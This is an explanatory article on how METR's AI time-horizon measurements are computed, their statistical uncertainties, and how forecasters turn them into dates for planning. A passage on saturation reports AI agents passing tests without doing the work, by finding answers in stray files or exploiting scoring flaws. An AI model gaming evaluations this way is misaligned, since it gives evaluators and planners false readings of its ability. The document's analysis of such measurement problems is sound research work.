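# How AI evaluation results are used in forecasting and strategic planning

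## Evaluation results and the plans that depend on them

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do under set conditions. In a typical one, an AI agent (a language model plus software that lets it run commands on a computer) tries to repair a faulty program, and a script then checks whether the program works. Companies, research institutes and governments use the results in two different ways.

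One use of AI evaluation results is to find a danger in a particular model. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) notes that many developers of the most advanced models have committed to choosing their safeguards based on measurements of specific abilities. For this use, testers check whether a model's abilities currently exceed a set threshold. The other use is forecasting. Forecasters extend the trend in results from many models, released over several years, to estimate the date when AI might reach some ability. Funders, AI developers and governments plan around that date.

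The same measurement error matters much more for a decision about releasing a model than for a forecast. If every measurement overstated what models can do by a factor of ten, anyone deciding whether one model is safe to release would be badly misled. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, an announcement by METR, the non-profit behind the best-known series of such measurements, estimates that a tenfold error would change the forecast arrival of a given ability by only about two years. Ten is about 3.3 doublings, which take 23 months if ability doubles every seven months. But this holds only if the error is the same factor for every model. If the error grows as tasks get harder, the slope of the trend is wrong too, and the forecast date can be off by much more.

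### From a test run to a decision

Results reach a plan in four steps.

1. Test runs become a score. A model attempts every task in a fixed set (the task suite) several times, and a statistical model condenses the successes and failures into one number. Once models solve nearly the whole suite, a state known as saturation, that number starts to depend on the analyst's choices: when METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model, the scores of recent models fell by up to 20%, and those of earlier models by less.
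2. Scores become a growth rate. The analyst plots each model's score against its release date and fits a line. The slope can mislead if steps that look equal on the scale are not equally hard, and Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found such a case in METR's data: the step from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for models than the step from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold.
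3. The growth rate becomes a date. The forecaster extends the line until it meets an ability that seems decisive, say the ability to finish a month-long project. The line may bend on the way, or success on tests may not carry over to ordinary work, which is the complaint of Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026).
4. The date becomes a decision. A foundation makes a grant, a company schedules its safety work, a ministry drafts a law. Here the planner can simply mistake what the date refers to: METR warns on its public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that a model with an eight-hour score cannot therefore automate all jobs.

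A plan may need a date because the best choice can depend on when an AI ability arrives. Suppose a foundation can fund only one of two research projects meant to prepare for a future ability. One project needs five years to produce usable results, and the other needs one year. Results that come before the ability are worth 3 for the five-year project and 1 for the one-year project, and late results are worth nothing. The expected value of the five-year project is then three times the probability that the ability is more than five years away, and the expected value of the one-year project is the probability that the ability is more than one year away.

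If a forecast gives a 60% chance of having five more years and a 95% chance of having one more year, the long project has an expected value of 1.8 and the short one 0.95. If the forecaster revises those probabilities to 20% and 85%, the values fall to 0.6 and 0.85, and the money should move to the short project, although nothing about either project has changed. The short project becomes the better choice when the chance of having five more years falls below a third of the chance of having one more year. The choice therefore depends on how much probability the forecast leaves for late arrival, not on the median date, which is the figure people tend to quote.

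This calculation is crude. Late results usually still have some value, and AI assistance might shorten the five-year project. Both points favour the longer project, but they only move the point at which the decision changes.

### Who measures and who forecasts

Three organisations supply much of the material for such decisions.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) tests how well AI models carry out long tasks without human help. In its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025), METR says it aims to comprehensively assess the near-term risk that people lose control of advanced AI systems, and to find better predictors of the capabilities that could lead to that loss of control.

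Epoch AI, a research organisation, collects results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and studies the trends in them. It compiles its own index from these results and also republishes METR's figures on a page titled *METR Time Horizons*.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, publishes probabilities for when AI milestones will be reached and revises them when new measurements appear. Kokotajlo is also the lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes as viral and "doom-laden".

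The work of METR, Epoch AI and the AI Futures Project overlaps. Epoch AI takes its time-horizon figures directly from METR, and the AI Futures Project revises its forecasts based on METR's findings. METR (2026) mentioned in a February progress report that one of its researchers had published a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. So when the three agree, a planner should not count that as three independent opinions.

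### The basic terms

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled human needs for the task. According to METR, an AI agent that succeeds at a two-hour task is typically several times faster than a person, so the time horizon measures how hard a task the model can manage, not how long it can run unattended.

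Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, for example, takes a person nine minutes. Rewriting part of a program that tests trading strategies on past data, so that it runs on a graphics processor and finishes about thirty times faster, takes about eight hours. Both tasks come from the suite of Kwa and colleagues. The nearest published example of a task that takes days is building a complete software library from scratch. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Philip Fox's explainer for policymakers, lists it among tasks of eight hours or more, and a library of any size would take a programmer well over a day. Good examples of this length are scarce because most of the tasks behind METR's original figures took people eight hours or less. The longest in the suite took 30 hours, or almost four working days.

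Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines each model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. It covers more kinds of test than the time horizon, but a point on the index has no everyday meaning, unlike an hour of skilled work. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, keeps its own version of the index.

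Uplift is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a person's or a team's work. A programmer who finishes in one day what would otherwise take two has an uplift of 2. Uplift varies between kinds of work, which is why OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) calls the uplift among the company's own researchers "jagged".

Uplift is easily confused with research acceleration, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up AI progress as a whole. For example, if a project spends half its time on programming and half waiting for experiments to finish, and AI makes the programming ten times faster without shortening the wait, the project takes 55% of its former time. An uplift of 10 in programming therefore gives an acceleration of about 1.8.

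A timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated ability. One milestone the AI Futures Project uses is the Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that, before the revision of November 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that this would happen before 2029. That left a 50% chance of 2029 or later, which a hurried reader will miss by shortening the forecast to "he expects it in 2028".

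### Why one paper became so influential

Until 2025, nobody had a good way to quantify AI progress over several years. In AXRP's interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, one of the paper's co-authors, described what usually happens to a benchmark. Models do badly at first, developers improve them, and eventually the scores get so close to the maximum that they are no longer informative. Then somebody builds a harder benchmark. To compare a model from 2019 with one from 2025, people had to estimate by intuition how much harder the later benchmarks were, and their estimates differed.

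The time-horizon paper of March 2025 replaced that judgement with measured completion times. METR paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and used the time successful attempts took as the measure of a task's difficulty. The researchers added 66 tasks that take people between one and thirty seconds, so that weak models could score at all. In one, the model must pick out the shell script from four files, and the right answer is "run.sh". The suite also included 97 longer software tasks and seven machine-learning research tasks of eight hours each, for a total of 170.

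On that scale, GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has a 50% time horizon of two seconds. OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model added in a later revision of the paper, has one of about 110 minutes, which is about 3,300 times as long. The models between them fall close to a trend in which the time horizon doubles about every seven months.

Measuring tasks by how long they take people helped as much as the range of tasks did. Toby Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), called human time a "common currency" for very different tasks. It also explained why models that could beat experts on exam questions could not be trusted with ordinary computer tasks, which had puzzled people who worked with them. Most exam questions are short, while jobs take much longer, and METR found that the models of early 2025 succeeded almost every time at tasks that take people less than four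 minutes but less than 10% of the time at tasks that take more than about four hours.

Kwa and colleagues extended their trend line and projected that AI systems would reach a horizon of one month of human work (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. They also listed reasons the trend might not hold. The paper showed planners, in one place, every step from test results to a projected date.

The chart spread quickly. By 24 March 2025 the Spanish-language news site Infobae had explained the metric to general readers in *Inteligencia artificial* (2025). Fox later called the chart a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, and suggested that a policymaker with time for only one indicator should arguably choose this one. In February 2026 the website of a British local radio station published *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), which opened by saying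 that the whole tech world seemed to be waiting eagerly for the next update of one graph. ErnestScribbler (2026) mentions in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that the chart was also being called "the most important chart in the world".

METR's metric is probably famous more because it is easy to understand than because it is precise. The tasks come almost entirely from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Rein explained that METR chose these fields because they are central to the risks that worry it most, AI developers concentrate on them, and a computer can check the answers. Automatic checking makes testing easier but limits what the metric covers, since a great deal of valuable work can't be checked that way. Ord thought that such a clear trend suggests the metric captures something real. That seems fair, but the trend doesn't establish what the metric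 captures or how much of a researcher's job that includes.

### Chronology to November 2026

- March 2025: METR publishes the time-horizon paper, with its first task suite (TH1).
- April to December 2025: METR measures new models as they come out, among them o3 in April, GPT-5 in August and Claude Opus 4.5 in December.
- January 2026: METR (2026) enlarges the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and names the new version Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1).
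- February 2026: METR opens its public tracker and adds Claude Opus 4.6.
- March 2026: METR corrects the mistake in its statistical model.
- April 2026: the journalist Timothy B. Lee, in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), warns that "the most famous chart in AI" may soon be obsolete.
- May 2026: METR adds an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, together with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.
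- September 2026: OpenAI publishes its first report on research acceleration inside the company. An expanded one follows in November.
- 5 November 2026: METR publishes its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI speeds up the company's own research.
- 10 November 2026: the AI Futures Project, citing that study, moves its forecasts to earlier dates.
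- 20 November 2026: Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, present METR's next set of measurements. The update brings in far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

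## Turning test runs into a time horizon

In March 2026, METR estimated the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, at 11 hours 59 minutes. The estimate is based on roughly 1,800 attempts by the model at 228 tasks and on data about how long the same tasks take people. METR could reasonably have made different choices at nearly every step of the calculation, and together these choices affect the estimate for this model by about a factor of two.

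### Choosing the tasks

The TH1.1 suite draws on three collections of tasks. HCAST supplies 157 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which take people from a minute to about 30 hours. RE-Bench supplies five machine-learning research tasks of about eight hours each, and SWAA supplies 66 questions that take seconds.

Each of the longer tasks consists of written instructions, starting files, and a program that scores the result. METR's original paper reports that at least one person completed each task, which confirmed that the instructions were sufficient. METR keeps about 85% of the tasks private so that AI developers don't accidentally or deliberately train their models on them.

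Similar tasks form a family. The crossword family, for example, includes building a 3×3 puzzle and building a 5×5 one. A model that can build the smaller puzzle can probably build the larger one too, so the second result adds little information. The 228 tasks belong to 79 families, and for most purposes the number of families is a better measure of how much evidence the suite provides.

The choice of tasks can also bias the result. METR explained in a January 2026 note on the metric's limits that test designers mostly write tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within a year or two. The designers try to make these tasks equally fair to people and models, but they can't be sure they've succeeded.

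### Timing people

"Human baseline" is METR's term for the time a person needs to complete a task. The original paper used more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, by professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience.

Only 286 of these people's 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded. METR ignores the failures, because people often gave up or went wrong for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. It then takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while the ordinary average is two and a half.

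Both conventions make tasks look shorter. METR estimates in its January note that using ordinary averages would raise task lengths by about 25%. Treating a failed five-hour attempt as evidence that the task takes more than five hours would raise them further.

The choice of people matters more. An "hour of human work" on METR's chart means an hour for a capable newcomer. METR gave some of its own internal software issues to outside contractors and to the programmers who maintain the code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. If that ratio held everywhere, a horizon of 12 contractor hours would be between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours of a maintainer's time. The ratio surely varies, since METR's test tasks need much less background knowledge than work on a familiar program does.

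Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR bases its results on an exceedingly small and biased sample of its own peers. The sample is certainly small. Nguyen and Fithian report that a task typically had about four attempts, and for 29% of the tasks METR had no usable timing and relied on an expert's estimate. Bias in the sample would affect the growth rate only if it differed between short and long tasks. Nobody can rule that out, because METR concedes in its note that most of the longer tasks have no baselines.

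METR's March 2026 sensitivity study compared the times of people who had completed the same task and estimated that about 80% of individual times fall within a factor of three of the task's true length. Averaging four successful attempts reduces that factor to about 1.65. When a researcher had guessed a task's length before anyone's time was available, 80% of the guesses fell within a factor of four. A task that the suite lists at eight hours based on a guess could easily be a three-hour task.

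### Attempts, scores and weights

An AI model typically attempts each task eight times. Some scoring programs return only pass or fail, while others return a score between 0 and 1. For these, METR sets a threshold above which the attempt counts as a pass. A model that passes five of its eight attempts has a success rate of 62.5% on that task.

The eight attempts provide less information than eight independent attempts would. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's attempts at a task either all passed or all failed in 83% of cases. If the attempts were independent, METR's curve would predict about 60%. Models tend either to have what a task requires or to lack it, so more attempts at the same tasks can't make up for having too few different tasks.

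METR then reduces the influence of large task families by weighting each task by one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. Each task in a family of 16 has a weight of 1/4, so the whole family counts four times as much as a task that is alone in its family, rather than sixteen times. The square root is a compromise between weighting every task equally and weighting every family equally. Dropping the weights changes the results by less than 10%.

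### Fitting the curve

The success rates generally fall as tasks get longer, and METR describes the fall with an S-shaped curve, the logistic function. For a task that takes people a time t, the probability that a given AI model succeeds is

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The two unknowns are h and β. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The odds of success are (h/t)^β, so halving the task length doubles the odds when β = 1 but raises them by only about half when β = 0.6.

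Any other horizon follows from the same two numbers. The length at which the model succeeds with probability p is h·(1/p − 1)^(1/β), which for 80% comes to h·(1/4)^(1/β). Take a model with h = 12 hours. If β = 0.6, a quarter raised to the power 1/0.6 is about 0.099, and the 80% horizon is about 71 minutes. If β = 1, it is a quarter of 12 hours, or three hours. The curves for these two cases look like this:

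| Length of task for people | Success rate with β = 0.6 | Success rate with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98.1% | 99.9% |
| 15 minutes | 91.1% | 98.0% |
| 1 hour | 81.6% | 92.3% |
| 3 hours | 69.7% | 80.0% |
| 12 hours | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 30 hours | 36.6% | 28.6% |

Claude Opus 4.6 resembles the β = 0.6 case, with an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. Two models with the same headline score can therefore differ greatly in reliability.

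The 80% horizon isn't an independent measurement, though. The curve has only two unknowns, so its top and bottom can't be fitted separately. METR points out in its note that a model that improves on hard tasks, those it solves 20% of the time, can end up with a lower 80% horizon, because the improvement flattens the curve, which then reaches 80% at a shorter task length.

The meaning of an 80% horizon is also somewhat unclear. Jonas Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, separates two definitions. Under the first, the horizon is the length at which a model has an 80% chance of solving a task of average difficulty for that length, which Moss says is roughly what METR computes. Under the second, it is the length at which the model has an 80% chance of solving a randomly chosen task of that length. The second horizon is shorter because tasks that are much harder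 than their length suggests lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it. Someone who plans to give a model varied work needs this shorter figure.

This method can't measure time horizons at higher reliability levels. METR estimates in its note that a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, which is more than the whole suite contains. Far fewer than 1% of those tasks could be faulty for the measurement to work. If 2% were broken, even a perfect model would score only 98%, and its estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

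### Why failures on easy tasks raise the score

METR chooses h and β by maximum likelihood, which means finding the values that make the observed results as probable as possible. Each result adds a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of its probability under the curve, so confident mistakes add large penalties. A failure adds about 0.7 to the total penalty if the curve's probability of success was 50%, but 6.9 if it was 99.9%. One unexpected failure on a trivial task therefore adds about as much penalty as ten results that could have gone either way.

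AI models sometimes fail trivial tasks. The fit can reduce the penalty for these failures only by predicting lower success rates on short tasks, and because a single slope governs the whole curve, this makes the curve flatter everywhere. Suppose a model solves 80% of three-hour tasks. A curve through that point falls to 50% at 12 hours if β = 1, but at about 30 hours if β = 0.6. Flattening the curve raises the time horizon of a strong model, because most of the evidence is at lengths where it usually succeeds, and lowers that of a weak model, because most of the evidence is at lengths where it usually fails.

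METR recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizons as if it had passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. Although this hypothetical model is strictly better than the real one, its 50% horizon fell from twelve hours to nine. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. The 80% horizon rose as it should for a better model, which is one reason to read the two figures together.

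The mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 had the same effect. Until then, its code subtracted a penalty proportional to β² from the likelihood it maximised. Statisticians use such penalties, known as regularisation, to avoid extreme estimates when data are scarce. Here the penalty pulled every slope towards zero, making every curve slightly too flat. That inflated the 50% horizons of strong models, reduced those of weak ones, and lowered almost all 80% horizons. Because the error raised the newest models' 50% horizons and lowered the oldest models', it also made progress look slightly faster than it was.

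### What the error bars cover

METR publishes a 95% confidence interval with each horizon. To compute it, METR repeatedly resamples its test results, a technique called the bootstrap. For each sample, it draws task families at random with replacement, so some families appear more than once and others not at all. It then draws tasks within each of those families, and attempts within each task, in the same way, and fits the curve again to the sample. The middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the interval.

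The interval shows how much the score could have changed if METR had written different tasks of the same kind. For most of the chart's history that was about a factor of two in each direction, but by late 2025 it was more. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and Thomas Kwa, who wrote METR's note, said he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Lee reported that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours.

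The intervals are wide because few tasks are close in length to the horizons being estimated. A model's results on five-second questions barely help determine whether its horizon is five hours or fifteen. In a December 2025 post, *How to game the METR plot*, the forum user shash42 counted just 14 tasks in the range that then decided the leading models' scores, so one or two extra successes could raise a horizon significantly. The user added that most of those tasks were cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning exercises, which AI developers train for anyway.

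Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than the intervals suggest, because all models face the same tasks. If the suite contains unusually easy eight-hour tasks, every strong model benefits. Even so, according to METR's note, it makes little sense to ask whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

The interval does not account for errors in the human times or for the possibility that the S-shaped curve has the wrong form. METR examined both in its March 2026 sensitivity study.

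### How far the analyst's choices move the result

METR concentrated on Claude Opus 4.6, the highest scorer at the time, because a model near the end of the suite leaves the most room for assumptions. The 50% horizon came out as follows:

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard curve, all tasks | 11 h 59 min |
| The same slope for every AI model, all tasks | about 8 h 20 min |
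| Standard curve, corrected for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Standard curve, private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Standard curve, private tasks only, corrected for noise | 5 h 20 min |

In a sensitivity study, METR tried eleven alternatives to its standard curve and compared most of them by how well they predicted results left out of the fit. For each model, it removed one family of tasks, fitted the curve to the rest, and predicted the missing results. The curve that gave all AI models the same slope predicted best. Evidently there are too few data to estimate a separate slope for every model, so trying to do so adds noise. Nguyen and Fithian later repeated the comparison, got the same result, and took the common slope as their starting point. Judged by predictive accuracy, a time horizon of somewhat over eight hours was therefore a better estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 than one of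 twelve hours.

Leaving out the public tasks cut the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 40%, while for most other models it changed the horizon by 5 to 10%. Training on the public tasks could produce such a drop, but METR concluded that the scores were probably legitimate and that a handful of tasks can move a horizon that far. It traced the drop almost entirely to RE-Bench, whose five tasks are all public. On four of them, Claude Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0, 25, 25 and 50% of attempts, and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86 to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks, and simple checks found no sign of memorisation. All four tasks reward patient optimisation, such as making a program run faster, which the model also does well elsewhere.

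METR worried most about noise in the task lengths. The largest values among noisy measurements are usually too large, so a task that tops the list at 25 hours was more likely overestimated than underestimated. The longest tasks are therefore probably shorter than estimated, which would give models that solve them too much credit. As a crude check, METR capped the length of every task at eight hours, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by 10 to 15%.

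To correct more fully for noise in the task lengths, METR added increasing amounts of artificial noise and recorded how the horizon changed. It then extrapolated that relationship back to zero noise. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR estimated that noise could account for 25 to 40% of the horizon under the standard curve. The extrapolation is a guess, because there is no data with less noise than the original, and METR said it couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. The agreement between the curves after the correction is more persuasive. The horizon fell by 36% under the standard curve but only 6% under the common-slope curve, which left both between 7.5 and 8 hours. Noise therefore seems to have inflated the standard curve's estimate.

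All these figures lie within the published interval of 5 to 66 hours, and METR considers the selection of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the analysis. But reasonable changes to the analysis usually lower the 50% horizons of the newest models, and many of them raise the 80% horizons. For Claude Opus 4.6, eight hours is a better single estimate than twelve.

### Whether equal steps on the chart are equally hard

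METR's curve assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for an AI model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, dropped that assumption in October 2026. They estimated from the data how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty for AI, using one flexible function for all 26 models and 228 tasks.

The conversion was close to METR's straight line over most of the range, but it was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes are only slightly harder for an AI model than tasks that take two minutes. A model just good enough to solve half of the two-minute tasks therefore needs only a small improvement to solve almost half of the 30-minute tasks. On METR's chart, that improvement appears as a 15-fold increase in time horizon, or nearly four doublings.

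So doublings in different periods aren't directly comparable. Models of the GPT-4 generation had horizons in or near the flat stretch, where small gains in ability or small measurement errors produced large jumps in the horizon. Counting doublings to compare the speed of progress then with the speed in 2026 treats unequal gains in ability as equal.

The two statisticians tested their curve on families of tasks they had held back. On average, it predicted better than the common-slope version of METR's curve on all twelve of their measures. The gains came mainly from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most single models the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The curves nearly coincide for the strongest models, so the new curve changes scores in the middle of the chart's history but barely changes the latest ones.

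Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each AI model from its results on all the tasks, without converting anything into hours. When they rescaled these scores to the units of METR's chart, the scores were almost identical to METR's horizons. METR's horizons matched the ability scores more closely than they matched Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons. METR's chart may therefore track ability very well even if the times on its vertical axis are slightly wrong. Such an error would matter little for ranking models, but more for interpreting a horizon of "15 minutes" literally.

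### When models reach the end of the suite

To put upper and lower bounds on a model's ability, METR needs tasks that the model can do and tasks that it can't. By 2026 it was running out of tasks that models couldn't do. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. The upper end of its interval, 66 hours, is more than twice the length of the longest task, so it comes from extending the curve beyond the observed data.

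An early version of Claude Mythos Preview went further, and in May 2026 METR gave its horizon only as "at least 16 hours". Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* describes the excitement this result caused on social media, where one enthusiast suggested that AI was "taking off". The measurement could not show how far beyond 16 hours the horizon was. If a model solves 80% of 16-hour tasks, its horizon is 64 hours with a slope of 1 and 161 hours with a slope of 0.6. The suite has no tasks of either length to test which estimate is right.

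Cheating makes saturation worse. An agent can pass a test without doing the work, for instance by finding the answer in a stray file or exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored such attempts. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, a gap of more than four and a half doublings, although the tasks were the same.

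Counting cheating as failure gives the lowest figure, counting it as success gives the highest, and discarding the attempts that involved cheating gives something in between. Each method has a flaw. Counting cheating as failure may understate an agent's ability, because the agent might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the agent with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts would be fair if agents cheated at random, but an agent has most reason to cheat on tasks it can't otherwise solve, in which case the remaining attempts overstate its ability.

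For forecasting when AI can take over real projects, counting cheating as failure seems the most sensible of the three options, since an employer can't use a forged result. But under this scoring, the time horizon could jump if a developer trains its next model to stop cheating, even without any gain in underlying skill, and the jump would look like progress on the chart.

### The longer tasks of November 2026

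METR responded to saturation with the TH2 suite, which supplied the longer and more open-ended tasks in the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues. Some of these tasks require judgment, according to Newsroom America. Once a suite again includes tasks long enough for the best models to fail, there are results on both sides of the 50% line, and the estimated time horizon depends less on the slope.

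They also make it much harder to measure how long people take. At 167 working hours a month, having four people complete each of four month-long tasks would take 2,672 hours, more than all the timed attempts in METR's original paper combined. Suites of long tasks will therefore have to rely on estimated lengths, and the estimates in the older suite were noisier than single timings. Newsroom America describes the new tasks as "estimated" to take people that long.

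No one knows whether the roughly straight conversion from human time to difficulty continues beyond a day. Nguyen and Fithian warn that it could become flat again, or steep. If it were flat between one day and one week, a small improvement would move models across that whole range within months, whereas if it were steep, they would appear to stall. A check based on METR's straight-line curve would not reveal either change. They therefore recommend that METR publish the conversion alongside the horizons as its task suites grow. Kinniment and colleagues' post does include an appendix on diagnostics for the time horizon.

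It is also less clear what a long horizon means. METR's tasks up to January 2026 were all self-contained, whereas most human projects that last months involve other people. METR asks in a note whether a three-year horizon means that an AI system could replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or that it could do the whole job alone. The older suite's data could not settle this because none of its tasks involved an exchange with a person.

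A new suite also breaks the series of scores unless older models take the new tests. When METR moved to TH1.1, it re-measured only 14 of the 33 models that had scores under TH1. METR said that developers had withdrawn some of the others, that models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3 would have needed significant changes to the software around them, and that others had been too far behind the leaders to affect the trend. The new scores mostly fell within the old intervals, but those intervals are so wide that a change of suite can keep scores within them and still shift the newest models by months of apparent progress.

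## Turning a series of scores into a growth rate

In January 2026, METR published three doubling times for one chart: 196 days for the period since 2019, 131 days since 2023, and 89 days since 2024. All three come from the same kind of calculation, but a planner who uses the shortest will expect AI to manage month-long tasks about a year and a half sooner than one who uses the longest.

### Fitting the line

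To find the growth rate, the analyst keeps only the models that had the longest horizon when they came out. In METR's January table, 17 of the 33 models with TH1 scores qualify, and 11 of the 14 with TH1.1 scores. The analyst takes the base-2 logarithm of each horizon, so that every doubling adds one unit, and plots it against the model's release date. The line through the points is

log₂ h = a + t/D,

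where h is the horizon, t the release date in days, a the starting level and D the doubling time. The method of least squares picks the values of a and D that make the total of the squared vertical gaps between the points and the line as small as possible. A doubling time of 196 days multiplies the horizon by about 3.6 each year. One of 89 days multiplies it by about 17.

In such a fit, a model's influence on the slope grows with its distance from the average release date, so the oldest and newest models matter most. Both are also hard to measure. The newest are near the limit of what the task suite can measure, and the oldest (GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5) were never run on the current suite, so METR fills in their scores from the older one.

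Keeping only the record holders adds a small bias. When several models have similar abilities and noisy scores, the one with the luckiest score is most likely to set the record. The series also has gaps because METR doesn't test every model. Its tracker lists Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a horizon.

A straight line on this scale means exponential growth. METR compared exponential, linear and hyperbolic curves on models released up to March 2025 and found that the exponential fitted much better. METR doesn't fit an S-shaped curve, which would eventually level off, because the horizons show no slowdown yet. Growth may still level off, but the ceiling is hard to estimate from only the early part of such a curve, because tiny changes in the data lead to very different estimates.

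### How the starting date sets the slope

Progress on METR's scale was slow for more than a year after GPT-4. The horizon on the TH1.1 suite rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to about five minutes for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, which is half a doubling in fourteen months. It then doubled six times in the next eighteen months, reaching 320 minutes with Claude Opus 4.5.

The doubling time is 151 days when measured from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, but 93 days when measured from GPT-4o. An analyst who starts in 2024 therefore leaves out the earlier period of slow growth. This can be justified because developers train models differently now, but it leaves fewer models to fit, and METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 is already wide, at 107 to 161 days.

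Changing the tasks also changes the slope. When METR moved from TH1 to TH1.1, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days. The horizons of older models had shrunk, by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4, while those of newer models had grown, by 55% for GPT-5 and 11% for Claude Opus 4.5. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

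Much of that change comes from a reduction of a few minutes in GPT-4o's horizon. Under TH1, GPT-4o had a horizon of 9.2 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 had one of 289 minutes, which gives a doubling every 113 days. TH1.1 lowers GPT-4o's horizon to five minutes, which accounts for about 85% of the extra growth between the two models. The fastest of METR's three slopes therefore starts in the least dependable part of the scale, between 2 and 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found that small differences in ability produce large differences in horizon.

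Starting just above that range gives slower growth. Lee puts OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, at 40 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 came slightly less than a year later and was three doublings higher, which works out to one doubling every 118 days. Two points are too few for a reliable trend, but four months is a safer estimate of the recent doubling time than three.

People often repeat a doubling time without its starting date. In November 2026, Newsroom America reported that METR's original plot showed a doubling every four months, but METR's headline figure in March 2025 was seven months.

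### From five hours to one month

Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 5.3 hours. One working month is 167 hours, about 31 times as long, which is very nearly five doublings. The projected date is therefore the model's release date plus five doubling times. The table also shows the projected dates if the true horizon was half or twice the measured one.

| Doubling time | 167 hours, starting from 5.3 hours | If the true start was 2.7 hours | If the true start was 10.7 hours |
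|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days (since 2019) | July 2028 | February 2029 | January 2028 |
| 131 days (since 2023) | September 2027 | January 2028 | April 2027 |
| 89 days (since 2024) | February 2027 | May 2027 | November 2026 |

The choice of slope moves the date by 17 months. A twofold error in the starting level moves it by one doubling time, or 3 to 6.5 months. The disputed difference between an 8-hour and a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 moves it by about 50 days at the fastest pace.

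The slope matters more the further ahead the forecaster looks. An error in the starting level shifts the forecast date by the same number of days whether the target is a month or a year of work, but the effect of an error in the doubling time grows with every doubling. The slowest and fastest lines reach a horizon of one working year (about 2,000 hours) two and a half years apart.

Uncertainty about the starting level also matters. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, a range of about two doublings, which would take more than a year at the slowest pace.

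### Errors that tilt the line

An error that inflates every task's length by the same factor does not change the slope of the trend. ErnestScribbler tested how much errors in the human times affect the results by carrying the uncertainty in those times through the whole calculation. Individual horizons changed by a factor of up to 2.3, and accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, but the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation.

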